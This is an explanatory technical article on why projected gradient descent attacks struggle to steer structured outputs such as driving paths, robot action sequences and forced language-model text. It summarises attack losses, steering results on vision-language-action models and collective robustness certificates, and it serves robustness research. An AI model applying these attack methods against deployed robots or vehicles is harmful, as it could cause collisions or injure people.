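# Why standard projected gradient descent attacks fail on structured, trajectory-level targets

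## What is a PGD attack, and what is a structured target?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Attackers usually find the alteration with projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches in many small steps. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD arguably the most widely used first-order attack, meaning an attack that works from gradients alone. Researchers developed PGD mainly for classifiers, networks that give one label to each image. Many networks now produce outputs with far more parts, such as the motion of every pixel in a video, a transcript, a vehicle's path, or the movements of a robot arm. An attacker may want such a network to produce one particular output, complete and coherent. Plain PGD can fall short of that goal, for reasons that vary by task.

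*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an example of an attack on a single label. A classifier labels a photograph "panda". Adding a pattern too faint to notice changes the label to "gibbon". The pattern alters each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain how such small changes can have a large effect. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker shifts every number by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every shift then raises the total, which grows by ε × m × n, where n is the count of input numbers and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. With ε = 8/255 and an average weight size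 of 0.01, each shift adds about 0.0003 to the total on average, and together they add about 47. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

### The PGD update

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. In a real network the slope changes along the way, so PGD takes shorter steps and measures the slope afresh before each one:

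δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign( ∇L( f(x + δₜ), y ) ) )

Here x is the original image, f the network and y the correct label. The perturbation after t steps is δₜ, the change that the attacker has so far added to the image. L is the attack loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from y. The gradient ∇L gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up. The sign function throws away the size of that rate and keeps only its direction, plus or minus. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes this step in plain terms: the gradient determines whether each pixel should become brighter or darker, and then all the pixels shift at once. The step size is α. Last comes the projection Π, which returns the result to the nearest point of the allowed set, the collection of perturbations that the attacker may use. (The attack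 climbs the loss, so "descent" looks like a misnomer; it is descent on the negative of the loss.)

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, the budget ε is 8/255 and the step α is 2/255. The pixel may end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack starts it at a random offset, say +3.

| Step | Sign of the gradient | Offset before projection | Offset after projection | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
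| start | – | – | +3 | 103 |
| 1 | + | +5 | +5 | 105 |
| 2 | + | +7 | +7 | 107 |
| 3 | + | +9 | +8 | 108 |
| 4 | − | +6 | +6 | 106 |

At step 3 the pixel overshoots, and the projection moves it back to the edge of its allowed range. At step 4 the gradient has changed sign because the other pixels have changed too, so the best direction for this pixel is now down. A pixel that starts at 250 has less room to increase, since brightness stops at 255. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) combines the limit on each pixel's change and the limit on brightness in one clipping formula.

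Projected gradient descent is a general optimisation method, which Yu's lecture notes, *Optimization for Data Science*, trace to papers of 1964 and 1966. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an image classifier with what they called the "basic iterative method", starting from the clean image and repeatedly taking a signed gradient step and clipping the result. A year later, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the same iteration from random points, called it PGD and argued that it was the strongest attack possible using gradients.

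As evidence, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images and compared the losses at which the runs levelled off. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses and no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attacker limited to gradients would do much better. They also trained a network on PGD examples to make it resistant to attack. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, it classified 87.3% of the clean images correctly. That fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack and to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, with the same budget and step as in the table above. These results all come from classifiers that give each image one label. Points with equally high loss are equally good for an attacker who wants any wrong label, but they may not be for one who wants a thousand outputs to come out as intended.

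### Why the projection is only clipping

The perturbation budget in these attacks limits the maximum norm (ℓ∞), which is the largest change to any one element. Each element can change by the full budget regardless of how much the others change.

This means the projection takes very little computation. Projecting means finding the allowed point closest to the current one. Squared distance is a sum with one term per element, and each limit applies to only one element. Yu shows that the problem therefore splits into separate one-dimensional problems, each solved by cutting the value off at −ε or +ε.

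Other limits do not apply to each element separately. The ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line length, limits all the elements together. Suppose a two-pixel perturbation is (6, 8), with length 10. Under an ℓ2 limit of 5, the projection shrinks the whole vector to (3, 4). Under a maximum-norm limit of 5, it gives (5, 5), which changes the direction as well as the length. *Frame the adversary* (2026) requires δᵀMδ ≤ ε², where the matrix M links elements to one another. For a perturbation δ outside that set, the projection is (I + 2λR)⁻¹δ, where R is the real part of M, I is the identity matrix and λ is just large enough to bring the result to the boundary. Unless R is diagonal, changing one element before the projection can change others after it.

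PGD clips the change to each input pixel separately, while a structured target constrains the network's outputs. In most vision networks, each output depends on many pixels, so gradient steps can still change those pixels in a coordinated way, even though each has its own limit. Element-by-element clipping therefore does not by itself explain why PGD fails on structured targets.

### The four parts of an attack

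An attack of this kind has four parts, and an attacker can replace any one of them and keep the rest.

*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) uses two allowed sets of image changes to attack vision-language-action (VLA) models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In the first, the attacker may change the whole camera image slightly, within a maximum-norm limit. In the second, the attacker may change only a small fixed region, called a patch, but can paint it in any colours.

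The attack loss stands in for the attacker's real goal. In pose estimation, where a network locates a person's joints in a photograph, the usual score is the share of joints placed within half a head's size of their true position. This score changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) compared two substitutes for it: the mean squared error used to train the network, and a new loss that multiplies the real error by a smooth measure between 0 and 1. This measure rises as the network scores its own answer further above the correct one. The new loss reduced the share of correct joints to zero in about 100 iterations, while mean squared error did not achieve equal success in 300. Both attacks used the same network and update rule, so the difference is due to the loss.

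PGD can use a loss that doesn't involve a label. In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), the attack pushes the internal representation of the perturbed image away from that of the clean one. This attack needs a random start because the two representations are identical at δ = 0, so the gradient is zero and the perturbation would stay at zero.

The optimiser covers the step rule, the step size, the number of steps and the number of random restarts. These settings vary widely between papers. At a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR10 network against attacks with 7 steps of 2/255, while *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* uses 500 steps of 1.2/255 in its strongest setting.

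The last part of the attack is the set of inputs on which the attacker computes the loss. For the panda, this was one photograph. An attacker who wants a shared perturbation, a single fixed change that works on many inputs, needs a sample of them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), another attack on VLA models, inserts the same patch into a batch of recorded camera frames and averages the loss over the batch. This approach relies on the frames resembling what the robot will see.

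When an attack fails, the final loss gives a first clue to the cause. If it is still high, either the optimiser missed a better solution or the allowed set contains none, and more steps or a larger budget can help to tell these apart. If the loss is close to its best possible value but the goal is still unmet, either the loss is a poor proxy for the goal or the attacker computed it on the wrong inputs.

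### Targets with many parts

A structured target is a desired output of many parts that must fit together. Four kinds come up repeatedly in the research on attacks.

A dense map has a value at every point, like a weather map with a temperature in every grid square. In computer vision, one example is optical flow, which gives each pixel an arrow showing its motion from one video frame to the next. In *CosPGD*, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) attacked a flow network with a target of zero everywhere, so that a moving scene would register as still. Plain PGD, which adds up the errors at all the pixels, reached the target in some parts of the picture but left others intact.

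Text is a sequence of symbols. The US standards institute NIST (2025) cites work by Carlini and Wagner, who altered recordings so that they sound almost the same but a speech recogniser transcribes them as any text the attacker chooses. A single wrong word in the transcript can make the attack miss its target.

A path of motion is a series of positions over time, such as the line a car will follow through a junction. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists attacks that alter a vehicle's recorded path so that a forecasting network mispredicts where the vehicle will go next. These attacks perturb a path as well as target one, and the altered path must still be one that a real car could drive.

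The last kind of target is a final physical state, such as a bowl being on a plate. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot is told to put a bowl on the stove, and the attacker, who may change only the wording of the instruction, wants it on the plate. The attack succeeds only if the bowl is on the plate at the end and the original task has failed. This target depends on a series of network outputs rather than any single one. Each action the model outputs changes the scene, which the next camera image then shows to the model. This is called a closed loop, and one complete run is called a rollout. Many different sequences of actions would put the bowl on the plate, and a sequence that matches the attacker's plan almost exactly can still drop it.

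### What the attacker knows and wants

PGD is a white-box attack because it needs the network's weights to compute gradients. NIST defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and explains that researchers assume this much knowledge to test systems against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most query it and read the answers. The attacker can estimate gradients from many queries, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one. Gray-box attacks lie between the two, for instance when the attacker knows a network's architecture but not its weights.

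For attacks on robots, it also matters whether the attacker can run the system, because the network's weights alone are not enough to predict how the world will respond to the robot's actions. *DRIFT* (2026) and *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* both assume a white-box attacker who has the VLA model's weights. The attacker in *DRIFT* gets no feedback from the running system, but the attacker in the second paper can also run complete rollouts while building the perturbation.

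An untargeted attack, such as the update above, aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired output and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss goes down. Kurakin and colleagues preferred targeted attacks for ImageNet, a photograph collection with so many classes that an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. They targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

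Untargeted and targeted attacks differ much more in difficulty when the output is structured. *DRIFT* is untargeted, so it succeeds whenever the robot fails its task, and a robot can fail in many ways. Making the robot complete a different task chosen by the attacker is much harder, so a high untargeted success rate is weak evidence that a targeted attack would work.

The literature uses "trajectory" for at least three things. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a "trajectory-level study" follows the successive perturbed images that PGD produces on its way to an adversarial example, and the networks under attack are ordinary classifiers of clothing pictures. In *DRIFT* and *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025), a trajectory is the series of internal steps by which a generative model turns random noise into a finished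 action or image. From here on, "trajectory" means a path of motion or a rollout unless stated otherwise.

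## Does PGD really fail on structured targets?

PGD can usually damage a structured output easily. If the attacker will accept any wrong path or any failed robot task, plain PGD with a small budget is often enough. Steering the output to a chosen path or task is harder. Experiments from 2026 tested PGD on both goals.

### Damaging a predicted path

In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that predict a car's path through an intersection. They ran the networks in an Audi Q8 test car at three intersections, but did not let the predictions control the car. Each network takes in 97 numbers that describe the car's motion, the lane and the ten nearest road users, and outputs a path of 20 steps. Two of the networks, a simple one and a transformer (the design behind most language models), learned by copying recorded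 driving. The third also trained against another network that learned to tell its paths from real ones.

The attacks could change each of the 97 numbers by at most 0.05. The fast gradient sign method took a single step of 0.05, while PGD took ten steps of 0.01. Both attacks maximised the mean squared distance between the predicted and true positions. The table gives the final displacement error, averaged over the three intersections. This error is the distance in metres between the last predicted point and the car's true position at that time.

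| Network | No attack | Single step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.05 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Transformer | 0.06 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Network trained against a second one | 0.05 | 2.3 | 6.4 |

PGD increased the error more than a hundredfold and did about three times as much damage as the single-step attack. The largest error at any one intersection was 7.99 metres. Mohan and colleagues conclude that a network's design strongly affects its stability under attack, but the networks' average errors differ by less than 0.1 metres. The transformer had the lowest PGD error at one intersection and the highest at the other two.

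The budget of 0.05 is larger than it looks because it applies to raw numbers in different units. It can shift another car's position by up to five centimetres, but it can also turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres, assuming curvature is in the usual unit of one over metres. Part of the error may therefore come from networks correctly following the altered road. The comparison between PGD and the single step still holds, since both had the same budget.

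This attack doesn't specify where the wrong path should go, so an eight-metre error to the left counts as much as one straight ahead.

### Choosing the kind of failure

An attacker can keep PGD's update rule and aim for a particular kind of failure by changing the loss. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, took this approach with DERAIL, an attack they tested on four driving planners. Each planner turns camera images into a map-like view from above, scores a fixed set of candidate paths and follows the one with the highest score. The sets range in size from 20 to 16,384 candidates.

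Picking the highest-scoring path has no useful gradient, because a small change in the scores usually doesn't change which path is picked. During the attack, Bouzidi and colleagues therefore replaced the pick with an average of all the candidate paths, weighted by a smooth function of their scores. A small change in one score then moves the average slightly, which gives PGD a gradient to follow. The finished image goes to the real planner, which still picks a single path.

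The DERAIL loss sums three terms. The first rewards forward distance and penalises sideways movement, so that the car drives into whatever is ahead. The second rewards sideways drift towards the edge of the road. The third rewards slow progress and abrupt changes of speed. The attack is otherwise ordinary PGD on the front camera image, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of 2/255. For comparison, the team ran PGD with the same settings on each planner's own training loss. The NAVSIM driving benchmark then simulated a car following each planned path. The table shows how often the car caused a collision.

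| Planner | No attack | PGD on the training loss | PGD on the DERAIL loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 9.1% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 29.8% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 30.7% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 8.0% | 25.8% |

The training loss is a poor predictor of collisions because it also includes errors in detecting other vehicles and labelling the road. PGD can therefore raise the loss without making the chosen path more dangerous. On GTRS-Dense, PGD raised the off-road rate from 1.0% to 10.7% but caused almost no extra collisions.

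Bouzidi and colleagues also checked whether the attack gradients point towards a collision by computing their cosine similarity with the gradient of a separate collision loss. The similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. On two recorded drives, DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50, while DP-Attacker, an earlier attack that maximises a version of the training loss, stayed close to zero on both. A larger budget made much less difference than a better loss. On GTRS-Aug, raising the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 increased the collision rate only from 50.6% to 54.4%.

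DERAIL gives the attacker some control over the kind of failure. Removing the sideways term from the loss cut the share of DiffusionDrive's paths that left the road from 40.5% to 3.8%. But the attacker has little control over the exact path. The forward and braking terms oppose each other, and removing the braking term raised the collision rate on three of the four planners. The combined loss works because many different paths end in a crash or off the road.

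These planners are also easier to attack because every candidate is already a coherent path. PGD only has to change which candidate the planner selects, much as it would change a classifier's label. An attacker would not have this advantage against a planner that generates its path point by point.

### Following a robot's internal steps

A better loss can also help an attacker who only wants a task to fail, though mainly when the budget is very small. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, compared two losses on π0.5, a VLA model that generates actions by flow matching. The model starts from random numbers and turns them into a short sequence of actions in five internal steps. At each step it computes a velocity and moves the whole sequence a little way along it:

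aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + Δτ · v(aₖ, τₖ, c)

Here aₖ is the action sequence after k steps, v is the velocity, and c stands for the camera image, the instruction and the robot's state. The number τₖ marks how far the process has got, and Δτ is the length of a step. The robot carries out the first five actions of the finished sequence, takes a new image and starts again.

The endpoint-only baseline attack, Visual-PGD, maximises the distance between the attacked and clean versions of those five actions. The team's attack, the Tau-Path Coupled Attack (TPCA), adds a term for the distance between the attacked and clean velocities at every internal step. The attacks are otherwise identical. Both run 40 PGD steps on each new camera image, so the attacker can adapt to what the robot has just done.

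The extra term may help PGD early on, before it has found velocity changes that reinforce one another. Under the update rule, if the attacked and clean versions start from the same random numbers, the change in the final actions is Δτ times the sum of the changes in velocity. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in this sum, so the endpoint loss does not reflect them. The extra term measures the size of each change separately. Pan and colleagues similarly suggest that the internal steps give PGD a denser signal, which they present as an interpretation rather than a proof.

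They tested both attacks on a task from LIBERO, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. The drop in the table is the task success rate without the attack minus the rate with it. The action shift is the average distance between attacked and clean actions. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a group of runs.

| Budget | Drop, endpoint-only PGD | Drop, TPCA | Action shift, endpoint-only PGD | Action shift, TPCA | Seeds |
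|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.41 | 1.91 | 9 |
| 2/255 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.43 | 9 |
| 1/255 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 8 |

At 3/255, endpoint-only PGD already made the robot fail almost every time, so TPCA had little room to improve on it. At 2/255, the two attacks differ by one or two runs. The gap is large only at 1/255, where results vary a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.16 for endpoint-only PGD and 0.21 for TPCA. The significance tests cover only the action shift, which was larger under TPCA in 25 of 26 paired comparisons.

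The samples are small. The team began with ten seeds and left out those where the robot succeeded in fewer than 80% of runs without an attack. The paper reports three trials per seed, but the drops it plots for individual seeds are multiples of 0.2, which would require five trials.

The step size may also have affected the gap at the smallest budget. It stayed at 0.007 (about 1.8/255) throughout, so at a budget of 1/255 a typical step was larger than the whole allowed change, and the projection cut much of it off. The number of steps clearly matters, since earlier trials with only three PGD steps produced a drop of about 0.07, even with the extra term and larger budgets.

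On two further LIBERO tasks, the same attacks were weaker. At 2/255, endpoint-only PGD caused drops of 0.22 and 0.43, compared with 0.35 and 0.47 for TPCA. At 1/255, endpoint-only PGD caused no failures on either task, and TPCA caused drops of only 0.02 and 0.05. TPCA produced the larger action shift in all 32 paired comparisons on these tasks. At 1/255, its shift was 71% to 94% larger than that of endpoint-only PGD, but the robot still nearly always completed the task.

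Pan and colleagues limit their conclusion to this one flow-matching model in simulation. They did not test defences, and they warn that the action shift does not measure collisions or injuries. The study shows that endpoint-only PGD can become too weak to disrupt a robot at very small budgets. Both attacks are untargeted, so the study does not test whether either loss can make the robot perform an action the attacker chooses.

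### Pushing an action towards a chosen value

PGD looks weaker in an earlier benchmark, *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which reports average PGD success rates of 17.0%, 20.1% and 2.5% on three VLA models. On the same models, FreezeVLA, an attack designed to make the robot stop responding, reached 95.4%, 73.3% and 59.8%. However, the PGD figures may not count ordinary task failures. The benchmark scores some attacks by task failure and others by whether the robot freezes, and it does not list PGD among those scored by task failure.

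Li and colleagues observe that existing attacks mostly made robots fail or freeze, and argue that imposing a long, precise sequence of actions is much harder. They got robots to carry out chosen sequences in 58.4% of trials on average, but they did so by tampering with the models' training data as well as their inputs.

Even a targeted attack may be measured only by how often it causes failure. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) includes a "targeted manipulation attack", but reports its results as the rate at which the robot fails its original task. That rate includes runs in which the robot reaches neither its own goal nor the attacker's.

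In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured steering separately from failure. They attacked eight world action models, which are robot models that predict both actions and upcoming video frames. For each model, they optimised a single perturbation of at most 4/255 and added it to every frame from every camera. The loss was the squared difference between one component of the robot's action and a target value, averaged over the predicted action steps. They set the target to that component's largest value in the dataset and left the other components unconstrained. After each gradient update, they clipped the perturbation to the 4/255 limit, as PGD does.

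They measured control by comparing the model's action under attack with the action it would have chosen for the same image without the perturbation. They expressed the average shift towards the target as a percentage of half the component's range. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the FastWAM model's success rate fell from 96% to 0%, and its action shifted by 91% towards the target. Across the three most easily steered models on LIBERO, shifts ranged from 56% to 91%. A fourth model, LingBot-VA, shifted by only about 20% but still failed at least 89% of its runs.

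Random noise with the same budget caused some task failures but barely moved the action towards the target. On LIBERO's longest tasks, it cut FastWAM's success rate from 94% to 52%, while the shift towards the target was −0.7%. Dai and colleagues conclude that task failure and targeted control are distinct effects.

Holding one action near a fixed value is still much easier than making a robot complete a task. To put a bowl on a plate, a robot has to lower its gripper, grasp the bowl, lift it, carry it to the plate, lower it and let go. The vertical part of the action changes direction several times, at moments that depend on where the bowl is. A shared perturbation would have to produce all these movements with the same pattern of pixels, so the differences between them would have to come from the changing scene. When the target is constant, the perturbation has to push the action in the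 same direction in every frame, so gradients from different frames are more likely to agree.

A constant target also stays valid wherever the robot ends up, while the right next move in a task depends on what has happened so far. A constant target allows partial success too, because an action that moves only part of the way towards it still adds to the average shift. The task of putting a bowl on a plate fails if the bowl doesn't reach the plate.

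Adding one more requirement can reduce the attacker's control. Dai and colleagues tried a version of the attack that also keeps the predicted video close to normal, so that someone checking the video is less likely to notice the attack. On FastWAM-Joint, the shift fell from 63% to 39% on one group of tasks and from 76% to 68% on another.

### How the measure decides the verdict

A study's choice of measure can determine whether PGD appears to succeed. Suppose an attacker makes three attempts to get a network to predict a particular path of 20 points. In two attempts, 19 points are 0.1 metres off and one is 4 metres off. In the third, every point is 0.5 metres off.

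| Measure | Last point 4 m off | One middle point 4 m off | Every point 0.5 m off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |
| Largest error | 4 m | 4 m | 0.5 m |
| Whole target: all points within 1 m | no | no | yes |
| Final state: last point within 1 m | no | yes | yes |

By mean error, the third attempt is the worst. By whole-target success, it is the only one that works.

Mean error is a reasonable measure for an untargeted attacker, who benefits from every extra metre of error. For a targeted attacker, it can hide parts of the output that PGD has barely changed, as in the optical-flow attacks that Agnihotri and colleagues studied. The largest error reveals that such parts exist, but a single outlier can determine its value. For a transcript, success on the whole target is a suitable measure.

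A final-state test, like the one in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, suits a robot because it checks only the result, whatever route the robot took. It can rank attacks differently from a measure based on individual actions. In an example from *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, three perturbations had lower action errors on recorded images than a fourth, but only the fourth made the robot complete the attacker's task.

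Success rates also depend on the threshold for success. Bouzidi and colleagues count an attack as successful if it lowers the planner's overall driving score by any amount. By that standard, a patch of random colours succeeded 100% of the time against GTRS-Aug on one recorded drive, although the collision rate stayed at 16.7%. PGD on the training loss succeeded 87% of the time against GTRS-Dense, where collisions rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

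An attack that is accurate at each step can also have a low rate of complete success. Suppose a run has 50 steps, and the attacker gets the intended action at each step with probability 0.98. On average, 49 steps match. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 match is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To match every step in 90% of runs, the attacker would need a probability of about 0.998 at each step.

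Steps in a real run are rarely independent, so the same 98% per-step match rate is compatible with very different shares of fully matching runs. That share could be as high as 98% if the mismatches all fall in a few bad runs, or zero if every run contains exactly one mismatch.

An attacker who wants only damage, however, benefits from having many steps. If each of 50 independent steps has a 2% chance of an error that ruins the task, about 64% of runs will fail.

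## How many outputs can one small perturbation control at once?

An attacker has to control all the outputs through the same input. Changing a pixel to move one point of a predicted path usually moves other points too. This limit depends only on the network and the perturbation budget, so a better optimiser does not remove it.

### When two outputs conflict

For small perturbations, a network behaves roughly like a linear function:

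Δy ≈ Jδ

Here Δy lists the changes in the outputs, and J is the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes with one row for each output and one column for each input element. To raise a single output, the attacker shifts each element according to the sign of its slope, as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. If the attacker wants to raise two outputs whose slopes for some element have opposite signs, any shift in that element raises one output and lowers the other.

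Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and two outputs, y₁ = 2a + b and y₂ = 2a − b.

| a | b | y₁ | y₂ | y₁ + y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Either output alone can reach 3. Their sum is 4a, which is at most 4, so together they can reach only 2 each.

An attacker who needs both outputs above 1.5 can succeed with a = 1 and b = 0, which gives (2, 2). But the sum of the outputs does not depend on b, so a summed objective has the same value at (3, 1) and (2, 2). PGD on this objective would push a up to 1 and leave b at its random starting value. If that value is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the attack fails half the time. A loss that gives more weight to the lower output would be better at (2, 2) than at (3, 1).

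The direction of the target also matters. If the attacker wants y₁ to rise and y₂ to fall by the same amount, changing a doesn't help, because it moves both outputs the same way. The difference y₁ − y₂ is 2b, so the attacker can only reach y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −1.

A larger budget eases these conflicts. With a = 1.5, for example, both outputs would reach 3. But a larger budget doesn't help when some outputs exactly determine another. If the network had a third output, y₃ = a, then y₁ + y₂ would equal 4y₃ at any budget, so the attacker could not set all three independently.

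### From two outputs to thousands

In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Mao, Gupta and colleagues applied the linear argument to networks with many outputs. They averaged the losses of M outputs and calculated the expected length of the gradient of that average. If the separate gradients are independent and have a mean of zero, they partly cancel, and the expected length falls in proportion to 1/√M. With 100 outputs, the gradient is about a tenth as long as with one.

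Correlation between the outputs' gradients weakens this effect. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, the formula becomes √((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M). With 100 outputs and ρ = 0.25, the combined gradient is still about half as long as for a single output, and adding more outputs never brings that ratio below √ρ.

Mao and colleagues tested the argument on a segmentation network, which labels each pixel of a street scene as road, car or another class. They treated each pixel as a separate output and attacked random subsets of different sizes. With larger subsets, the gradients were smaller and the network kept more of its accuracy under attack. The gains slowed as the chosen pixels were packed more densely, because neighbouring pixels are correlated.

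This theory covers the average loss in an untargeted attack. The total loss over all M outputs can still grow with M, in proportion to √M if the gradients are independent.

Mao and colleagues also argued that training a network on more tasks makes it more robust. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues disputed this in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022), finding that blindly adding tasks gives a false sense of robustness. Their objection is about training, and gradients that point in different directions cancel when summed no matter how the network was trained.

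Gradients do not always conflict, though. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) describes attacking several networks at once with one perturbed input. The networks' gradients were positively correlated, and the main difficulty was that the largest gradients dominated the others. Networks trained for the same job may well share weaknesses, whereas the parts of a structured target can require quite different changes to the input.

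### Guarantees for many outputs at once

A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can change a prediction. For a network with many outputs, the simplest approach is to certify each output separately and count those that pass. This count is too pessimistic because it allows the attacker a different perturbation for each output.

In the two-output example, suppose an output counts as changed once it exceeds 2.5. A perturbation can push either output above 2.5, so certifying each one separately can't guarantee that either stays unchanged. But no perturbation can push both above 2 at the same time, so at least one always stays unchanged.

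*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, first published in 2021, that requires the attacker to use a single perturbation for all outputs. Checking every possible perturbation would take too long, so the method relies on the fact that in some networks each output depends on only a small part of the input, its receptive field. An attacker who wants to change outputs with separate receptive fields therefore has to split the perturbation budget between them.

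Suppose ten outputs have separate receptive fields, each output is certified against six changes, and the attacker can make 20 changes in total. If each output is certified separately, none is guaranteed to stay the same, because the attacker could use all 20 changes on any one of them. But altering an output takes at least seven changes, so the attacker can alter at most two, and at least eight stay the same. When receptive fields overlap, one change can affect several outputs. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore used a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to find the distribution of changes that leaves the fewest outputs certified.

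The certificate was tested on networks that sort scientific papers into topics using a graph of their citations. Each prediction depends only on papers up to two links away. On the Citeseer graph of 2,110 papers, the average certifiable number of deleted features rose from 7.18 to 351.73. This average is taken over budgets, meaning the number of deletions allowed, with each budget weighted by the share of papers certified at it.

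The 351 deletions are a total for the whole graph, about one for every six papers. The guarantee for any single prediction is no stronger than before. The collective guarantee improves only because an attacker cannot use the same deletion to change predictions in two distant parts of the graph.

If every output depends on the whole input, the method has no advantage over certifying outputs separately. It also loses its advantage if the attacker can add links, since a new link can bring any paper into another's receptive field.

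In many image networks, each output can depend on the whole image but relies mostly on nearby pixels. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, extended the method to these networks. They built on randomised smoothing, which runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Stronger noise can give a stronger guarantee, but it also makes the answers less accurate. The localised version adds little noise near the pixels being labelled and more noise further away. Each prediction then comes with a guarantee that it cannot change as long as

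Σ w_d · |δ_d|ᵖ < η

Here δ_d is the change to input element d, and η sets the overall strength of the guarantee. The exponent p is 2 when perturbations are measured by Euclidean length. The weight w_d is small where the noise is strong, so changes to distant elements, which receive strong noise, count for little. A linear program again finds the attacker's best way to divide a single perturbation budget.

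Schuchardt and colleagues tested this on U-Net, a segmentation network, dividing each photograph into a grid of 15 cells. In one setting, separate certificates guaranteed nothing beyond a perturbation length of 0.45, while the collective certificate extended to 1.15. But the method needs a separate set of noisy images for each cell. With the same total number of images, standard smoothing did better over most of the range. They conclude that U-Net is local enough to benefit from the method, but not always enough to make up for the extra sampling.

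These certificates hold against PGD and any other attack within the budget. They limit how many predictions can change, whatever the predictions change to. An attacker who wants particular wrong labels faces at least the same limit, since getting each of those labels requires changing a prediction. However, the lack of a certificate does not mean that an attack exists.

### How much text an attacker can control

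Language models let researchers measure control over many outputs directly, because they can make the target text as long as they like. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, attacked models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector of numbers called activations. Fort added a perturbation to the first few vectors and optimised it to make the model continue with a random sequence of tokens. The longest sequence that the attack could force in half of the trials followed a simple law:

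t_max = κ · f · a / n

Here a is the number of vectors the attacker controls, f is the fraction of each vector the attacker can change, and n is the number of texts that share the perturbation, each with its own target. The constant κ, the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens one vector can control. For Pythia-1.4B, κ was about 128, so half a vector could control about 64 tokens.

To compare models, Fort defined attack resistance as the number of input bits an attacker must control to determine one output bit. In Pythia-70M, a vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. An attacker who controls one vector can determine 24.2 tokens, each worth about 15.6 bits because the model chooses from 50,304 tokens. Dividing the 8,192 input bits by the resulting 378 or so output bits gives a resistance of 21.7.

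| Model | Numbers per vector | Tokens controlled per vector | Attack resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

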